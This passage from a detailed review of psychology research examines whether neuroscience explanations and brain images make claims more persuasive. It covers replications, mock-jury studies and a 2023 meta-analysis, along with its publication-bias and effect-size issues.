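There is too little evidence to rule out an effect of age or general education. Most of the experiments used undergraduates who were similar in both, so they offer almost no comparison. Väth and colleagues tested people of widely varying age and education, but they did not analyse age, and they combined education with neuroscience training. According to Väth and colleagues, the 2016 study of the reductive allure found that people with higher scientific literacy, or who had taken science courses, were better at the related task of telling good explanations from bad ones. However, that skill did not protect the students at Villanova from the allure.

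### What the reader already believes

All of these experiments used topics on which few readers have strong opinions, such as why people overestimate what others know. Scurich and Shniderman instead chose topics people feel strongly about, and predicted that neuroscience would appeal to readers only when it supported what they already thought. Psychologists call this tendency motivated reasoning.

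The participants, US citizens recruited through Mechanical Turk, first gave their views on several social issues, including the death penalty and abortion. They then read an invented newspaper article about a brain-imaging study. In the first experiment, the article described violent offenders whose brains were scanned after they watched a video of either an execution or an inmate in solitary confinement. Some participants read that activity in the prefrontal cortex differed between the two groups of offenders, and that the lead researcher, who explained that this area is related to impulsiveness and aggression, had concluded that the death penalty deters crime. The others read that there was no difference and that the death penalty is not a deterrent.

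The article in the second experiment described researchers who scanned fetuses while playing a sound that causes slight pain in babies. They treated activity in the parietal lobe as a sign of pain. In one version, they found this activity in the second trimester, and a campaigner argued that second-trimester abortions should therefore be illegal. In the other, they did not find it, and a campaigner argued that these abortions should therefore be legal.

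Both imaginary studies rely on reverse inference, inferring impulse control from prefrontal activity or pain from parietal activity, so a careful reader had reason to doubt them whatever the result. Participants answered ten questions, such as how scientific the study was, how likely others were to reproduce it and how persuasive they found the neuroscience. Scurich and Shniderman combined the answers into one score and left out people who were neutral on the issue.

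| | Death penalty | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (opposed / neutral / in favour) | 150 (56 / 25 / 69) | 149 (41 / 21 / 87) |
| Interaction between prior view and result | F = 8.02, p = 0.005 | F = 17.73, p < 0.001 |
| Advantage of a study that agrees with the reader | about 0.5 standard deviations | about 0.8 standard deviations |

The last row is converted from the reported F values, assuming that equal numbers of people read each version. Opponents of the death penalty rated the study higher when it found no deterrent effect, and supporters did the opposite. The same happened with abortion. Overall, neither side was more impressed by neuroscience, and neither result was more convincing.

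Michael and colleagues found that adding a sentence about the brain to circular explanations raised their ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations. The advantage of an agreeable conclusion is at least as large. The comparison is rough, because a score based on ten questions is less noisy than a single rating, which makes standardised differences larger. The score also mixes judgements of the method with judgements of how persuasive the study was. Someone with good reasons to think that executions don't deter crime can find a single contrary study unpersuasive without misjudging its method. Scurich and Shniderman take no position on whether readers should let a study's result affect their opinion of its quality.

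Neither experiment had a version without neuroscience, so they can't show whether the brain scans made the studies more convincing than, say, crime statistics would have. In a well-known 1979 experiment, people judged ordinary research on the death penalty in the same selective way. The new results show that this bias also affects how people judge neuroscience. People could still have a small general preference for explanations that mention the brain. Scurich and Shniderman expect the bias to be weaker on less divisive topics.

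In The Jury Expert (2014), a magazine for trial consultants, Shniderman advised lawyers to be cautious with neuroscientific evidence and to pay close attention to jurors' existing attitudes when selecting them. The psychiatrist Robert Galatzer-Levy replied with the example of three US Supreme Court cases on the death penalty and life imprisonment for juveniles. The briefs relied more and more on brain research, but in his view the court used it at most to support opinions it already held. He thinks the people who wrote the briefs were more impressed by neuroscience than the judges were, though a written judgment can't prove what persuaded a judge.

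The psychologist Ekaterina Pivovarova objected in the same issue that jurors rarely hear scientific evidence without an opposing expert or a cross-examination, either of which might weaken the bias. A 1984 experiment outside neuroscience gives this idea some support. Lord and colleagues found that people told to consider both sides of the argument were significantly less selective in the evidence they accepted. Scurich and Shniderman regard this as a promising remedy for neuroscience too, but had not tested it.

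## Brain images and the failure to replicate their effect

Most of the experiments described so far tested sentences, but critics of popular neuroscience often worry more about pictures. A reader may mistake a brain scan for a photograph of someone thinking, and so accept whatever claim it illustrates. For about four years, psychologists seemed to have good evidence that brain images make research more believable. Most later experiments found no such effect.

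### Three experiments with students

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, asked whether adding a picture of the brain to a report of brain research makes the report more convincing. Their participants were all undergraduates who took part for course credit.

In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles of about 300 words. Each article drew a conclusion that its data did not support. One reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves maths skills. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the same result and one with no picture. The students rated each article from 1 to 4 on how much they agreed that its scientific reasoning made sense.

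Participants rated the reasoning higher when the article had a brain image than when it had a bar graph or no picture. The paper shows the averages only in a chart, but its test statistics imply a gain of about 0.15 points over either alternative. The bar graph did not raise ratings of the reasoning, but it did raise ratings of the writing (2.90, compared with 2.92 for the brain image and 2.77 for plain text).

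Brain images are also more visually complicated than bar graphs, which could have impressed the students. The second experiment therefore compared brain images with topographical maps, which show activity across the scalp as coloured regions on a round outline of the head. These maps are just as colourful, but fewer people would recognise them as pictures of brain activity. The 128 students gave higher ratings to articles with the brain image.

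The third experiment used a real BBC article, *Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals*, which contained no errors of reasoning. Some of the 108 students saw it with a brain image and the others without. For half, the article ended with a researcher's criticism of the idea that brain scans could detect real criminals. All rated how much they agreed with the conclusion that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. Those who saw the image agreed more by 0.26 points on the four-point scale, but they did not find the article's title any more appropriate.

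| Experiment | Students | Brain image compared with | Effect size | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | No image | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 156 | Bar graph | (one figure for the experiment) | 0.004 |
| 2 | 128 | Topographical map | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 108 | No image | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The p-values in the table are calculated from the reported test statistics. McCabe and Castel treat all three results as significant at the 5% level, but the second, t(127) = 1.85, is below the 1.98 that a two-sided test requires. It would be significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, but they do not mention using one. The second experiment was also the only one that tested whether visual complexity explained the effect, so the evidence against that explanation was weak.

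McCabe and Castel acknowledged that the effects were not large. They suggested that students had already seen so many brain images in the press that the articles without one benefited too. They argued that the effect occurs because a brain image gives an abstract mental process a physical basis, which appeals to people who like reductive explanations.

### What a scan shows that a bar graph does not

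McCabe and Castel described their pictures as "informationally equivalent", meaning a reader could learn the same facts from any of them. Martha Farah and Cayce Hook disagreed. In the television article, the bar graph shows only the total activity in the temporal lobe during each task. The brain image also shows that the active areas within the lobe had similar locations and shapes in both tasks.

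The article's argument depends on television and arithmetic using the same part of the brain. A brain image showing activity in the same place for both supports this better than a bar graph showing similar amounts of activity, because different parts of a large lobe could produce equal totals. The topographical map is also weaker evidence than a scan, because it estimates activity from a few widely spaced points on the scalp and so locates it less precisely. Students who gave the brain image more weight may have been responding sensibly to better evidence.

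This objection weakens the comparisons in the first two experiments, but it doesn't make the students' ratings correct. Even if television and arithmetic activated the same spot in the brain, it wouldn't follow that one improves the other. The scan could fairly make the first step of the argument more plausible to a reader, but the last step was still a mistake. The objection is also weaker against the third experiment, in which the image accompanied an article whose text already contained the findings.

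### How the claim grew

By late 2012, according to Michael and colleagues, other publications were citing McCabe and Castel's paper nearly 40 times a year, often with more confidence than its results justified. For example, an article in an education journal claimed that brain images make "both educators and scientists" more likely to believe statements, although McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates. Hook and Farah quote a writer who called neuroimaging "that fast-acting solvent of critical faculties".

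The original 2008 study tested sentences about the brain and used no brain images, as KNKX (2013) correctly notes, but some people also cited it as evidence about pictures. Even Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*, say that the 2008 study's explanations came with neuroimages. The evidence for an effect of brain images therefore came almost entirely from McCabe and Castel's three experiments.

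### Ten replications of the lie-detector article

Michael and colleagues wanted to extend the finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten replications of McCabe and Castel's third experiment with the original materials, and 1,971 people completed them. They chose this experiment because it had produced the largest effect and had compared separate groups of readers who saw either a brain image or no image. The first experiment used different articles and a different question, and the second had no condition without an image.

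The first five replications used the article without the paragraph of criticism, since McCabe and Castel had found that the criticism made no significant difference to the effect of the image. Michael and colleagues then examined the original raw data and found that the image had raised agreement more among students who read the criticism (d = 0.56, p = 0.04) than among those who did not (d = 0.31, p = 0.27). They had expected the opposite, because criticism should make readers more careful. Their first five replications had therefore tested the half of the original experiment with the weaker result, so they used the article with the criticism for the other five.

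The original difference between the two versions may well have been due to chance. Each half of the experiment had only 54 students, and one result can be significant and the other not even when the two don't differ reliably. Running both versions still made the replications fairer, because they included the condition in which the image had the largest effect.

| Replication | Participants | Recruited from | Criticism in the article | Gain from the image | 95% confidence interval |
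|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | Mechanical Turk | No | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 75 | Undergraduates | No | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.48 |
| 3 | 45 | High school students | No | 0.11 | −0.16 to 0.39 |
| 4 | 368 | Mechanical Turk | No | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.07 |
| 5 | 529 | Undergraduates | No | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| 6 | 113 | Mechanical Turk | Yes | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| 7 | 68 | General public | Yes | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
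| 8 | 191 | Mechanical Turk | Yes | −0.06 | −0.25 to 0.14 |
| 9 | 194 | Mechanical Turk | Yes | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.37 |
| 10 | 191 | Mechanical Turk | Yes | −0.02 | −0.21 to 0.17 |

Only the seventh of the ten replications found a significant gain, and barely (p = 0.048). If the image had no effect, ten experiments would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. In four of the ten, people who saw the image agreed slightly less than those who did not.

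Michael and colleagues combined the ten results with the two halves of the original experiment and estimated a gain of 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). This is about 2% of the scale's range, compared with about 9% for the original gain of 0.26. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of around 0.6, so the pooled gain is a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need more than 2,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

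The pooled estimate also includes data from the original study, whose result the replications were testing. Without those data, the ten replications, weighted by precision, give a gain of about 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. That interval is consistent with a tiny effect but excludes one even half as large as the original.

### What the low heterogeneity means

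Even with an average near zero, the effect could be strong in some groups and absent in others. The team therefore estimated how much the true effects differed between experiments (heterogeneity). The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.13. Sampling error alone could account for all the variation in the table, including the apparently larger gains when people read the article on paper. Neither participants' age nor their education changed the effect.

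The same figures give a rough prediction interval of −0.1 to 0.25 points for the true effect in another experiment of this kind. Even the upper end is no larger than the effect that McCabe and Castel reported.

But the heterogeneity is low partly because the experiments all used the same article, image and question. Their agreement is good evidence about that article, but little evidence of how much the effect would vary with other topics and pictures. The topic may also be unusual, because the article itself is about what brain scans can do, and readers may already have opinions on lie detection that a picture won't change.

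### Other articles and other pictures

Gruber and Dickerson (2012), in *Persuasive images in popular science*, gave each of 183 undergraduates one of four versions of a news article to test whether the artistic and science-fiction pictures that often illustrate popular science would affect readers as well as fMRI images. They found no significant differences between the versions. But with about 46 students per version, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the 0.40 in McCabe and Castel's third experiment, so it is weak evidence on its own.

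Hook and Farah tested 988 Mechanical Turk workers in three experiments. In the first, 180 people read short descriptions of invented studies. According to one, obese people have more trouble resisting food because a brain area involved in impulse control is less active when they look at pictures of food. Some participants saw a brain scan beside the text, others a bar chart, and others an ordinary photograph, which for the obesity study showed cookies.

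| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Brain scan | Photograph | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning made sense | 77.6 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| Interesting | 78.1 | 70.4 | 69.7 |
| Innovative | 54.9 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| Worthy of taxpayer funding | 53.7 | 46.0 | 40.8 |

People found the research significantly more interesting with a scan than with either alternative. They also thought it more innovative and more worthy of funding than with a bar chart, but not reliably more than with a photograph. They rated the reasoning higher with the scan too, but not significantly so, and with about 60 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

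The later experiments were larger and used real news stories of about 400 words, on food cravings, bullies who enjoy seeing others in pain, and why people find babies appealing. Hook and Farah expected brain images to be more striking when they illustrated such personal subjects. In the second experiment, 194 people gave nearly the same ratings with scans as with photographs. In the third, with 614 people, agreement with the articles' conclusions averaged 3.72 out of 5 with a scan, 3.74 with a photograph and 3.67 with a bar chart. The confidence interval for the difference between scan and photograph runs from about −0.15 to 0.11 points, which excludes an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (about 0.26 points here). The gain in interest also disappeared.

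It isn't clear why the scans made the invented studies more interesting but not the real ones. The first result may have been due to chance. A picture also makes up more of what someone takes in when it comes with five sentences rather than 400 words, and the news stories may have been interesting enough without one.

None of these three experiments had a version without any picture, so they show only that a scan is no more convincing than a photograph or a chart. An irrelevant photograph can make a claim more believable. The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when the claim appeared beside a photo of a bowl of macadamias. A later experiment found that such an effect could last for two days. If Hook and Farah's photographs had this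 effect, their scans could have had an equal effect that the comparison would not detect. The ten replications by Michael and colleagues don't have this problem, because they compared the image with plain text.

One earlier finding seemed to support the idea that brain images persuade. Keehner and colleagues (2011) showed people five kinds of brain picture, including slices, three-dimensional brains and maps of the scalp, and asked how credible the research was. They tested whether complexity, realism, familiarity and three-dimensionality affected the ratings. Only three-dimensionality did, and Hook and Farah point out that this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. With four tests, at least one would pass the usual threshold by chance nearly a fifth of the time. The experiment also had no condition without a brain picture, so it could only show whether some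 brain pictures persuade more than others.

### When readers can compare

Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, ran five experiments and found an effect of brain images in only one. The first four, direct and conceptual replications of some of the 2008 experiments, showed no bias towards brain images. The fifth showed a bias, and it combined the conditions that seemed most likely to produce one. The text contained weak arguments and no description of neuroscience, the image was a realistic three-dimensional brain in colour, and each participant rated versions with and without the image.

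The effect of the brain image depended on the order in which participants saw the two versions. When the version with the image came second, the image raised ratings by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Participants who saw the image first rated the two versions about the same (d = −0.02). If the image itself made an argument more convincing, these participants should also have rated the version without it lower.

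The order effect fits two explanations. The image may seem like an improvement to people who have just read similar material without it, while readers with nothing to compare it with may take it for granted. A less interesting possibility is that participants noticed the new picture, guessed that the experimenters expected it to matter, and adjusted their ratings.

It may also help explain the original results. The average of the two orders is about 0.24, close to the 0.26 and 0.20 that McCabe and Castel reported for their first two experiments, in which every student rated articles with different pictures. Their students may really have preferred the brain images, but only because they could compare them with something else. This doesn't explain their third experiment, in which each student saw only one version. Michael and colleagues repeated that experiment ten times and found a significant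 gain only once.

People rarely read the same news story with and without a scan, so an effect that requires a comparison would have little influence on newspaper readers. But jurors may see one side present a brain image while the other presents a graph or only testimony. In a later mock-trial experiment at Arizona State University, 408 people read about a criminal case with either one neurological expert or two opposing ones. Those who read about two experts were harsher when the prosecution had the brain image and more lenient when the defence had it.

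### Scans in front of jurors

Most mock-trial experiments have tested whether an image adds anything to expert testimony. Hook and Farah report that in two earlier sets of experiments, also by Schweitzer and others, mock jurors found neuroscientific testimony more convincing than other testimony, but adding a brain image made no difference. But according to Baker and colleagues, participants in one of these studies who had not seen a brain image said it would have been the most helpful kind of evidence, ahead of DNA and eyewitness testimony.

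Baker and colleagues tested whether brain images at least attract more attention. They tracked the eye movements of 73 students who read about Donny Adams, a man accused of assaulting his neighbour after a stone from the neighbour's lawnmower cracked his window. A neurologist testified that damage to Adams's frontal lobe could have impaired his self-control. The text appeared beside either MRI scans of his brain and a normal one or a bar graph comparing the activity in the two brains.

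The students looked at the graph more often than at the scan, mainly because they spent more time on its caption. The graph probably needed more explanation. This result counts against the idea that brain images are more memorable because they capture attention. The type of picture did not affect the students' verdicts or the punishment they thought Adams deserved, but those who saw the scan thought he was more likely to offend again without treatment (6.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.44).

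The difference in expected reoffending could come from a bias towards images, but Farah and Hook's point about information also applies here. The scan showed a large dark area of damaged tissue, while the graph showed only lower activity. Physical damage seems more permanent than low activity, so a reader could reasonably expect the man with the visible damage to be more likely to reoffend.

Baker, Ware and colleagues (2017), in *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias*, describe three waves of research. The earliest studies found a bias, the second wave repeatedly failed to find one, and the newest studies found it again under certain circumstances. The description is fair, but the second wave includes the largest and most direct tests, so the circumstances in which the bias appears matter more than the number of studies on each side.

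### Why the picture added so little

Michael and colleagues suggest that the image added little because the article already contained neuroscience, and BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests the same. This explanation fits Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' finding that a picture added almost nothing to a sentence about the brain. It also fits Schweitzer and colleagues' fifth experiment, in which the picture helped and the text described no neuroscience, although the other special conditions in that experiment could equally have been responsible.

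The neuroscience in the text may already persuade readers. This can explain why the image has a small effect, but not why the effect shrank after 2008. McCabe and Castel's students read the same neuroscience in the same article that year, and their ratings still rose by 0.26 points when they saw the image.

The other proposal is that readers had become more sceptical of neuroscience, since by 2012 newspapers had begun to criticise exaggerated claims about the brain. This is unlikely, because a sentence about the brain still raised ratings in the five text replications described earlier.

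Readers could also have grown used to the pictures without becoming sceptical of the science. Schweitzer's team suggested that people had seen more neuroimages by then, and ASU News' *Researchers show brain neuroimages have lost 'wow factor'* has the same idea in its title. The text replications can't rule this out, because a picture could become ordinary while a sentence about the frontal lobe still sounds like an explanation. But no one measured the effect of the same image at regular intervals, so there is no direct evidence of a decline. Chance more likely made the first estimate too high, since the original experiments were small and their results were close to the threshold of significance.

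Michael and colleagues also discuss why a brain image might be less persuasive than a photograph of macadamia nuts. Pictures help people understand and remember a text when they connect it with something the reader already knows, as a diagram of a bicycle pump does. The resulting feeling of ease can make a claim seem truer. But a scan of the frontal lobes, they write, may be no more useful than an ink blot to a reader who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are or how fMRI works.

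If this is right, people who know something about the brain should respond more strongly to the image than people who know nothing about it. The experiment by Im and colleagues, described earlier, gives some support for this, but it combined the scan with a claim about the brain, so it can't show that the image caused the effect.

Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* argues that psychologists should ask when brain images persuade people, not whether they do. It applies the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to resolve similar contradictions in research on persuasion. According to this model, people respond mainly to a message's arguments if they are willing and able to think about it, and otherwise to incidental features such as an attractive speaker. A brain image should therefore be most persuasive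 to tired, distracted or uninformed readers.

The ten replications offer a rough test of this prediction. In the online experiments, Michael and colleagues excluded the 24% to 31% of participants who failed an attention check. If the image persuaded careless readers in particular, including them should have increased the estimated effect, but it fell from 0.07 to 0.04 points. This result is not decisive, because people who skim may miss the picture or answer at random, either of which would dilute an effect. A better test would keep readers' attention on the article but make its argument hard to evaluate, for example by giving them too little time or a topic they know nothing about.

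## How large the effect is, and on what

An added sentence about the brain raised ratings in most of the experiments described so far, while an added picture mostly did not. The gains from a sentence ranged from almost nothing to nearly a point on a seven-point scale. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations, to estimate the typical effect and find out what makes it larger or smaller. Their meta-analysis appeared in *Public Understanding of Science*, and no later one seems to have replaced it.

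The collection includes studies that compared neuroscience with other information, whether participants rated explanations, judged scientific claims or decided criminal cases, and it uses only laypeople's responses. It therefore covers more than the seductive allure effect, because some of the neuroscience, such as evidence of a defendant's brain damage, is relevant to the decision.

### The average and the spread around it

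Bennett and McLaughlin estimated an average effect of g = 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. With an effect of 0.25, about 60% of people who read the neuroscience give a rating above the average of those who did not. In the experiments described earlier, ratings on the scale from −3 to +3 had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.8 points, so an effect of 0.25 is between a quarter and nearly half a point.

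A between-subjects experiment would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference for an effect of this size. The 60 experiments had 218 observations on average, and an experiment with that many people in two equal groups would have only about a 45% chance. Many experiments would therefore miss the effect even if it were equally strong in all of them.

But the effect varies between experiments. The meta-analysis reports an I² of 87.2%, which means that about 87% of the variation in the experiments' results comes from differences in their true effects, and the rest from sampling error. The prediction interval shows how large those differences are, which I² does not, because it also rises when the experiments are more precise. The interval runs from −0.22 to 0.72, which implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost as large as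 the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, neuroscience lowers ratings in about one experiment in seven, and raises them by more than half a standard deviation in about as many.

In the Göttingen classroom data, which appeared after the meta-analysis, the brain sentence lowered students' ratings by 0.22 points, or about 0.18 standard deviations, averaged over the good and the circular explanation. The average effect in the meta-analysis is in the opposite direction, but this result falls within the lower end of the prediction interval.

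Leaving out eight outlier experiments reduced the average effect to 0.20. If every experiment had the same weight, those eight would have averaged around 0.6. The 0.20 figure is a better guide to what a new experiment will find, but the outliers aren't necessarily mistakes, and some materials may really have an effect near 0.6.

### Which experiments found larger effects

Bennett and McLaughlin then compared groups of experiments after removing the outliers, so the figure to compare each group with is 0.20, not 0.25.

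| Experiments | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| Without the eight outliers | 0.20 |
| Within-subjects | 0.28 |
| Between-subjects | 0.18 |
| Participants rated satisfaction or their own understanding | 0.28 |
| Participants rated agreement | 0.09 |

Experiments that used text also found larger effects than experiments that used brain images.

The effect was larger when participants could compare versions with and without neuroscience. This fits the experiment in which a brain image helped only readers who had already seen the version without it. People usually read only one version of a news story, so 0.18, the figure for participants who saw one version, is probably the better estimate for everyday reading.

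Part of the gap could come from how a meta-analysis standardises the results of within-subjects experiments. Suppose the true effect is 0.20 and each person's two ratings correlate at 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings, instead of the standard deviation of the ratings, gives 0.26 from the same responses.

The groups of studies also overlap. For example, the ten replications of the lie-detector article used a brain image, compared separate groups and asked readers whether they agreed with a conclusion. These replications therefore lower the averages for images, between-subjects designs and agreement. If only one of those features weakened the effect, the other two would appear to weaken it too.

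Experiments that change one feature at a time avoid this problem. In the experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, students answered the same question about every explanation. Adding a sentence about the brain strongly affected their answers, while adding a picture had almost no effect, so the advantage of text does not come only from the questions researchers ask about it. Rhodes and colleagues found that the same neuroscience increased readers' sense of understanding more than their ratings of the article, which supports a real difference between outcomes.

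Bennett and McLaughlin conclude that the effect varies more with the materials and the question than with participants' characteristics, such as dualist beliefs. Individual experiments have likewise failed to find a link between dualism and susceptibility to the effect. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis covered only laypeople, so it provides little evidence about expertise in neuroscience.

### More satisfied but hardly more convinced

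The largest difference in the table is between experiments on satisfaction and experiments on agreement. The meta-analysis groups satisfaction with metacomprehension, a person's judgement of their own understanding. On these ratings, about 61% of people who read the neuroscience score above the average of those who didn't, compared with only about 54% on agreement.

A reader can be more satisfied without being more convinced because the two ratings measure different things. The text about the curse of knowledge presents the finding as established, so the reader has no disputed claim to accept or reject. She rates only how well the explanation shows why the finding occurs. If the frontal-lobe sentence makes her feel that she has an answer, her rating rises, even though her beliefs about how people guess haven't changed.

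In the lie-detector article, by contrast, readers said whether they agreed that brain imaging can be used to detect lies. To agree more strongly, they have to change their minds about what brain imaging can do, and their views also depend on what they already knew and how plausible they find the claim. The experiments on the death penalty and abortion suggest that such prior views can matter more than an added mention of the brain.

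People may also be wrong to feel that they understand more. Bennett and McLaughlin write that the effects do not objectively change understanding. Consistent with this, people in the experiment on reductive details thought the details had taught them more but remembered the explanations no better. Cruz and Lombrozo also found that jargon makes explanations more satisfying but harder to comprehend.

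If the effect is mostly on satisfaction, the most likely harm is that readers stop asking questions too early. A student who accepts the frontal-lobe sentence may believe nothing false about the curse of knowledge, but still never learn that people have trouble setting their own knowledge aside. An effect on agreement would be more serious for a newspaper reader or a voter, because irrelevant neuroscience could then make them believe false claims.

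Neuroscience can sometimes change what people believe or intend to do, even though the average effect is 0.09. Im and colleagues found that readers thought articles about learning were more credible when they included a neuroscience claim and a scan, though those claims were arguably relevant. Neuroscience can also undermine a message. Väth and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Silas and colleagues in which explanations with irrelevant neuroscience affected people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccination. They take the data to suggest that clear and simple information is more effective than technical language.

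Mock-jury experiments measure a third outcome, a verdict or a sentence, and their findings are mixed. The meta-analysis found a weaker effect on verdicts than on satisfaction. Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019), in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, conclude that such evidence makes some decisions more lenient, for example about the death penalty, and that brain images have no special power to persuade. Individual experiments have produced conflicting results about images. In one by Gurley and Marcus, described in *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases*, images of brain damage made students more likely to find a defendant not guilty by reason of insanity. Perricone, Baskin-Sommers and Ahn (2022), in *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing depends on how one conceives*, suggest that results conflict because the same evidence can make a defendant seem less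 to blame but also more permanently dangerous. They asked 784 people to sentence a man for a violent assault, before and after reading testimony that his genes and his small amygdala put him at risk of antisocial behaviour. People told that prison exists for retribution shortened the sentence, while those told that it exists for public safety or rehabilitation lengthened it. Every group read the neuroscience, so the experiment can't show whether other unfavourable evidence about the man's character would have had the same effect. But it shows how an average near zero could hide strong reactions in both directions. Jurors who respond to such testimony are not making the mistake that the seductive allure experiments test for, because a defendant's brain can be relevant to his sentence.

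### Choices that affect the estimate

Bennett and McLaughlin did not preregister their meta-analysis, so nobody can check whether the results influenced which studies they included, which conditions they compared and what they counted as an outlier. The preprint describes the comparisons between study designs and between text and images as planned, but readers cannot verify this.

Bennett and McLaughlin's average is probably too high because, when a study had several conditions with neuroscience, they used the strongest one. If that was the condition with the most neuroscience, the average reflects explanations with more neuroscience than is typical. If it was the condition with the largest measured effect, the average is also inflated by chance. For example, when a study has two equally effective neuroscience conditions with 50 people in each, chance will make one average higher than the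 other, and always using the higher one inflates the effect by about 0.08 standard deviations. With three such conditions the inflation is about 0.12, nearly half of the overall estimate of 0.25. The inflation across the whole meta-analysis must be smaller, because many studies had only one neuroscience condition.

The meta-analysis also merged the ratings of good and circular explanations. For the novices in the 2008 study, the merged gain would be about 0.47 points, although good explanations barely gained and circular ones gained almost twice that much. A study in which both kinds gained 0.47 points would look the same in the meta-analysis, even though neuroscience would not have made its readers any worse at telling the two apart. The meta-analysis therefore can't settle whether neuroscience hides bad reasoning, which was the main worry in 2008.

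The meta-analysis may also understate the effect on circular explanations because it combines them with good explanations and images. Michael and colleagues tested only circular explanations, and their five text replications found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation, even though they compared separate groups of readers. The meta-analysis's figure for between-subjects experiments is 0.18.

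Bennett and McLaughlin say they found the distinction between satisfaction and agreement "serendipitously", so they formed the outcome groups after seeing the data. This weakens the evidence for the distinction, because there are many ways to sort 60 experiments and researchers are more likely to notice a grouping that produces a large gap than one that doesn't.

The gap of 0.19 between the two outcomes is probably real, but much less certain than if it came from a test of a single prediction. By a rough calculation, the gap is about two and a half times its standard error if the 52 experiments left after removing the outliers split evenly between the outcomes and their true effects varied as much as those of the full set. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred tries. Someone who tried ten unrelated groupings would find at least one such gap by chance about 10% of the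 time.

A direct test would give people the same text with or without neuroscience, and ask half of them how satisfying it is and the other half whether they agree with its claim. If the true effects are 0.28 and 0.09, the test would need about 3,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them, which is more than a quarter of the number of observations in the meta-analysis.

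### Experiments that nobody published

Bennett and McLaughlin found evidence of publication bias, a preference for publishing striking results, which may have inflated the first estimate, from 2008. A common sign of this bias is that small experiments show larger effects than big ones.

Small experiments can report larger effects than big ones for reasons other than publication bias. Linden, Pollet and Hönekopp (2024), in *Publication bias in psychology*, examine the possibility that researchers who expect a large effect reasonably recruit fewer people. In the seductive allure meta-analysis, within-subjects experiments, which need fewer participants, also found larger effects, so the pattern could appear even if researchers published every result. Some publication bias is still likely, since the first estimates for both sentences and images were well above those of the replications.

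The meta-analysis answers this worry with a fail-safe N, the number of unpublished experiments with no effect that it would take to make the average non-significant. Robert Rosenthal introduced the method in 1979. Each experiment has a z-value, the number of standard errors between its result and zero. The formula uses the sum of these values and the number of published experiments, k:

fail-safe N = (sum of z / 1.645)² − k

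A large value of Rosenthal's number does not rule out publication bias, even though thousands of forgotten experiments seem unlikely. *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* points out that there are no benchmarks for judging the number and that different versions of the method can give very different answers. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* explains that the method assumes the unpublished experiments have an average effect of zero, and that it neither identifies publication bias nor adjusts for it.

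Fail-safe N can mislead because it assumes that the unpublished experiments have an average z-value of zero. Suppose that neuroscience had no effect at all, and that researchers published an experiment only when its z-value was above 1.645, which happens by chance 5% of the time. They would have to run 1,200 experiments to publish 60. The published z-values would average 2.06, which gives a fail-safe N of about 5,600. Only 1,140 unpublished experiments would exist, yet the published effect would be entirely false. Because the most positive results were published, the unpublished ones would be slightly negative on average, and together they would cancel out the published ones.

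A fail-safe N can't show how much lower the average would be with every experiment included. Experiments that would have been reported whatever their results are more useful. The five text replications by Michael and colleagues are of this kind, and all of them showed gains. So is the preregistered online experiment by Väth and colleagues, published after the meta-analysis. In that experiment, the brain sentence raised ratings by about 0.28 standard deviations, give or take 0.11, for the 346 participants without a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. This figure is converted from odds by the standard method of multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π.

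Each of those participants saw explanations with and without neuroscience, so the right comparison is the meta-analysis's figure for within-subjects experiments, which is also 0.28. The match is partly luck, given the margin of error and the rough conversion. The researchers also departed from their plan by including people who had rated fewer than four explanations, though excluding them made no noticeable difference. Still, publication bias is unlikely to have created most of the effect of a sentence about the brain, because a preregistered experiment found an effect of the same size. For brain images, unselected experiments point the other way, since the ten replications found almost no effect.

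### Whether the effect is declining

Bennett and McLaughlin tested whether later experiments found smaller effects, as they might if decades of news about brain research had made readers harder to impress. The estimated change in effect size was −0.011 a year, which was not statistically significant.

The data are weak evidence that the effect has stayed the same. The estimated fall of 0.011 a year adds up to 0.11 over a decade, almost half of the average effect. The 95% confidence interval around this estimate includes zero, so it must extend at least as far in the other direction, to −0.022 a year. The data are therefore compatible with no change, but also with a fall that would remove most of the effect in ten years.

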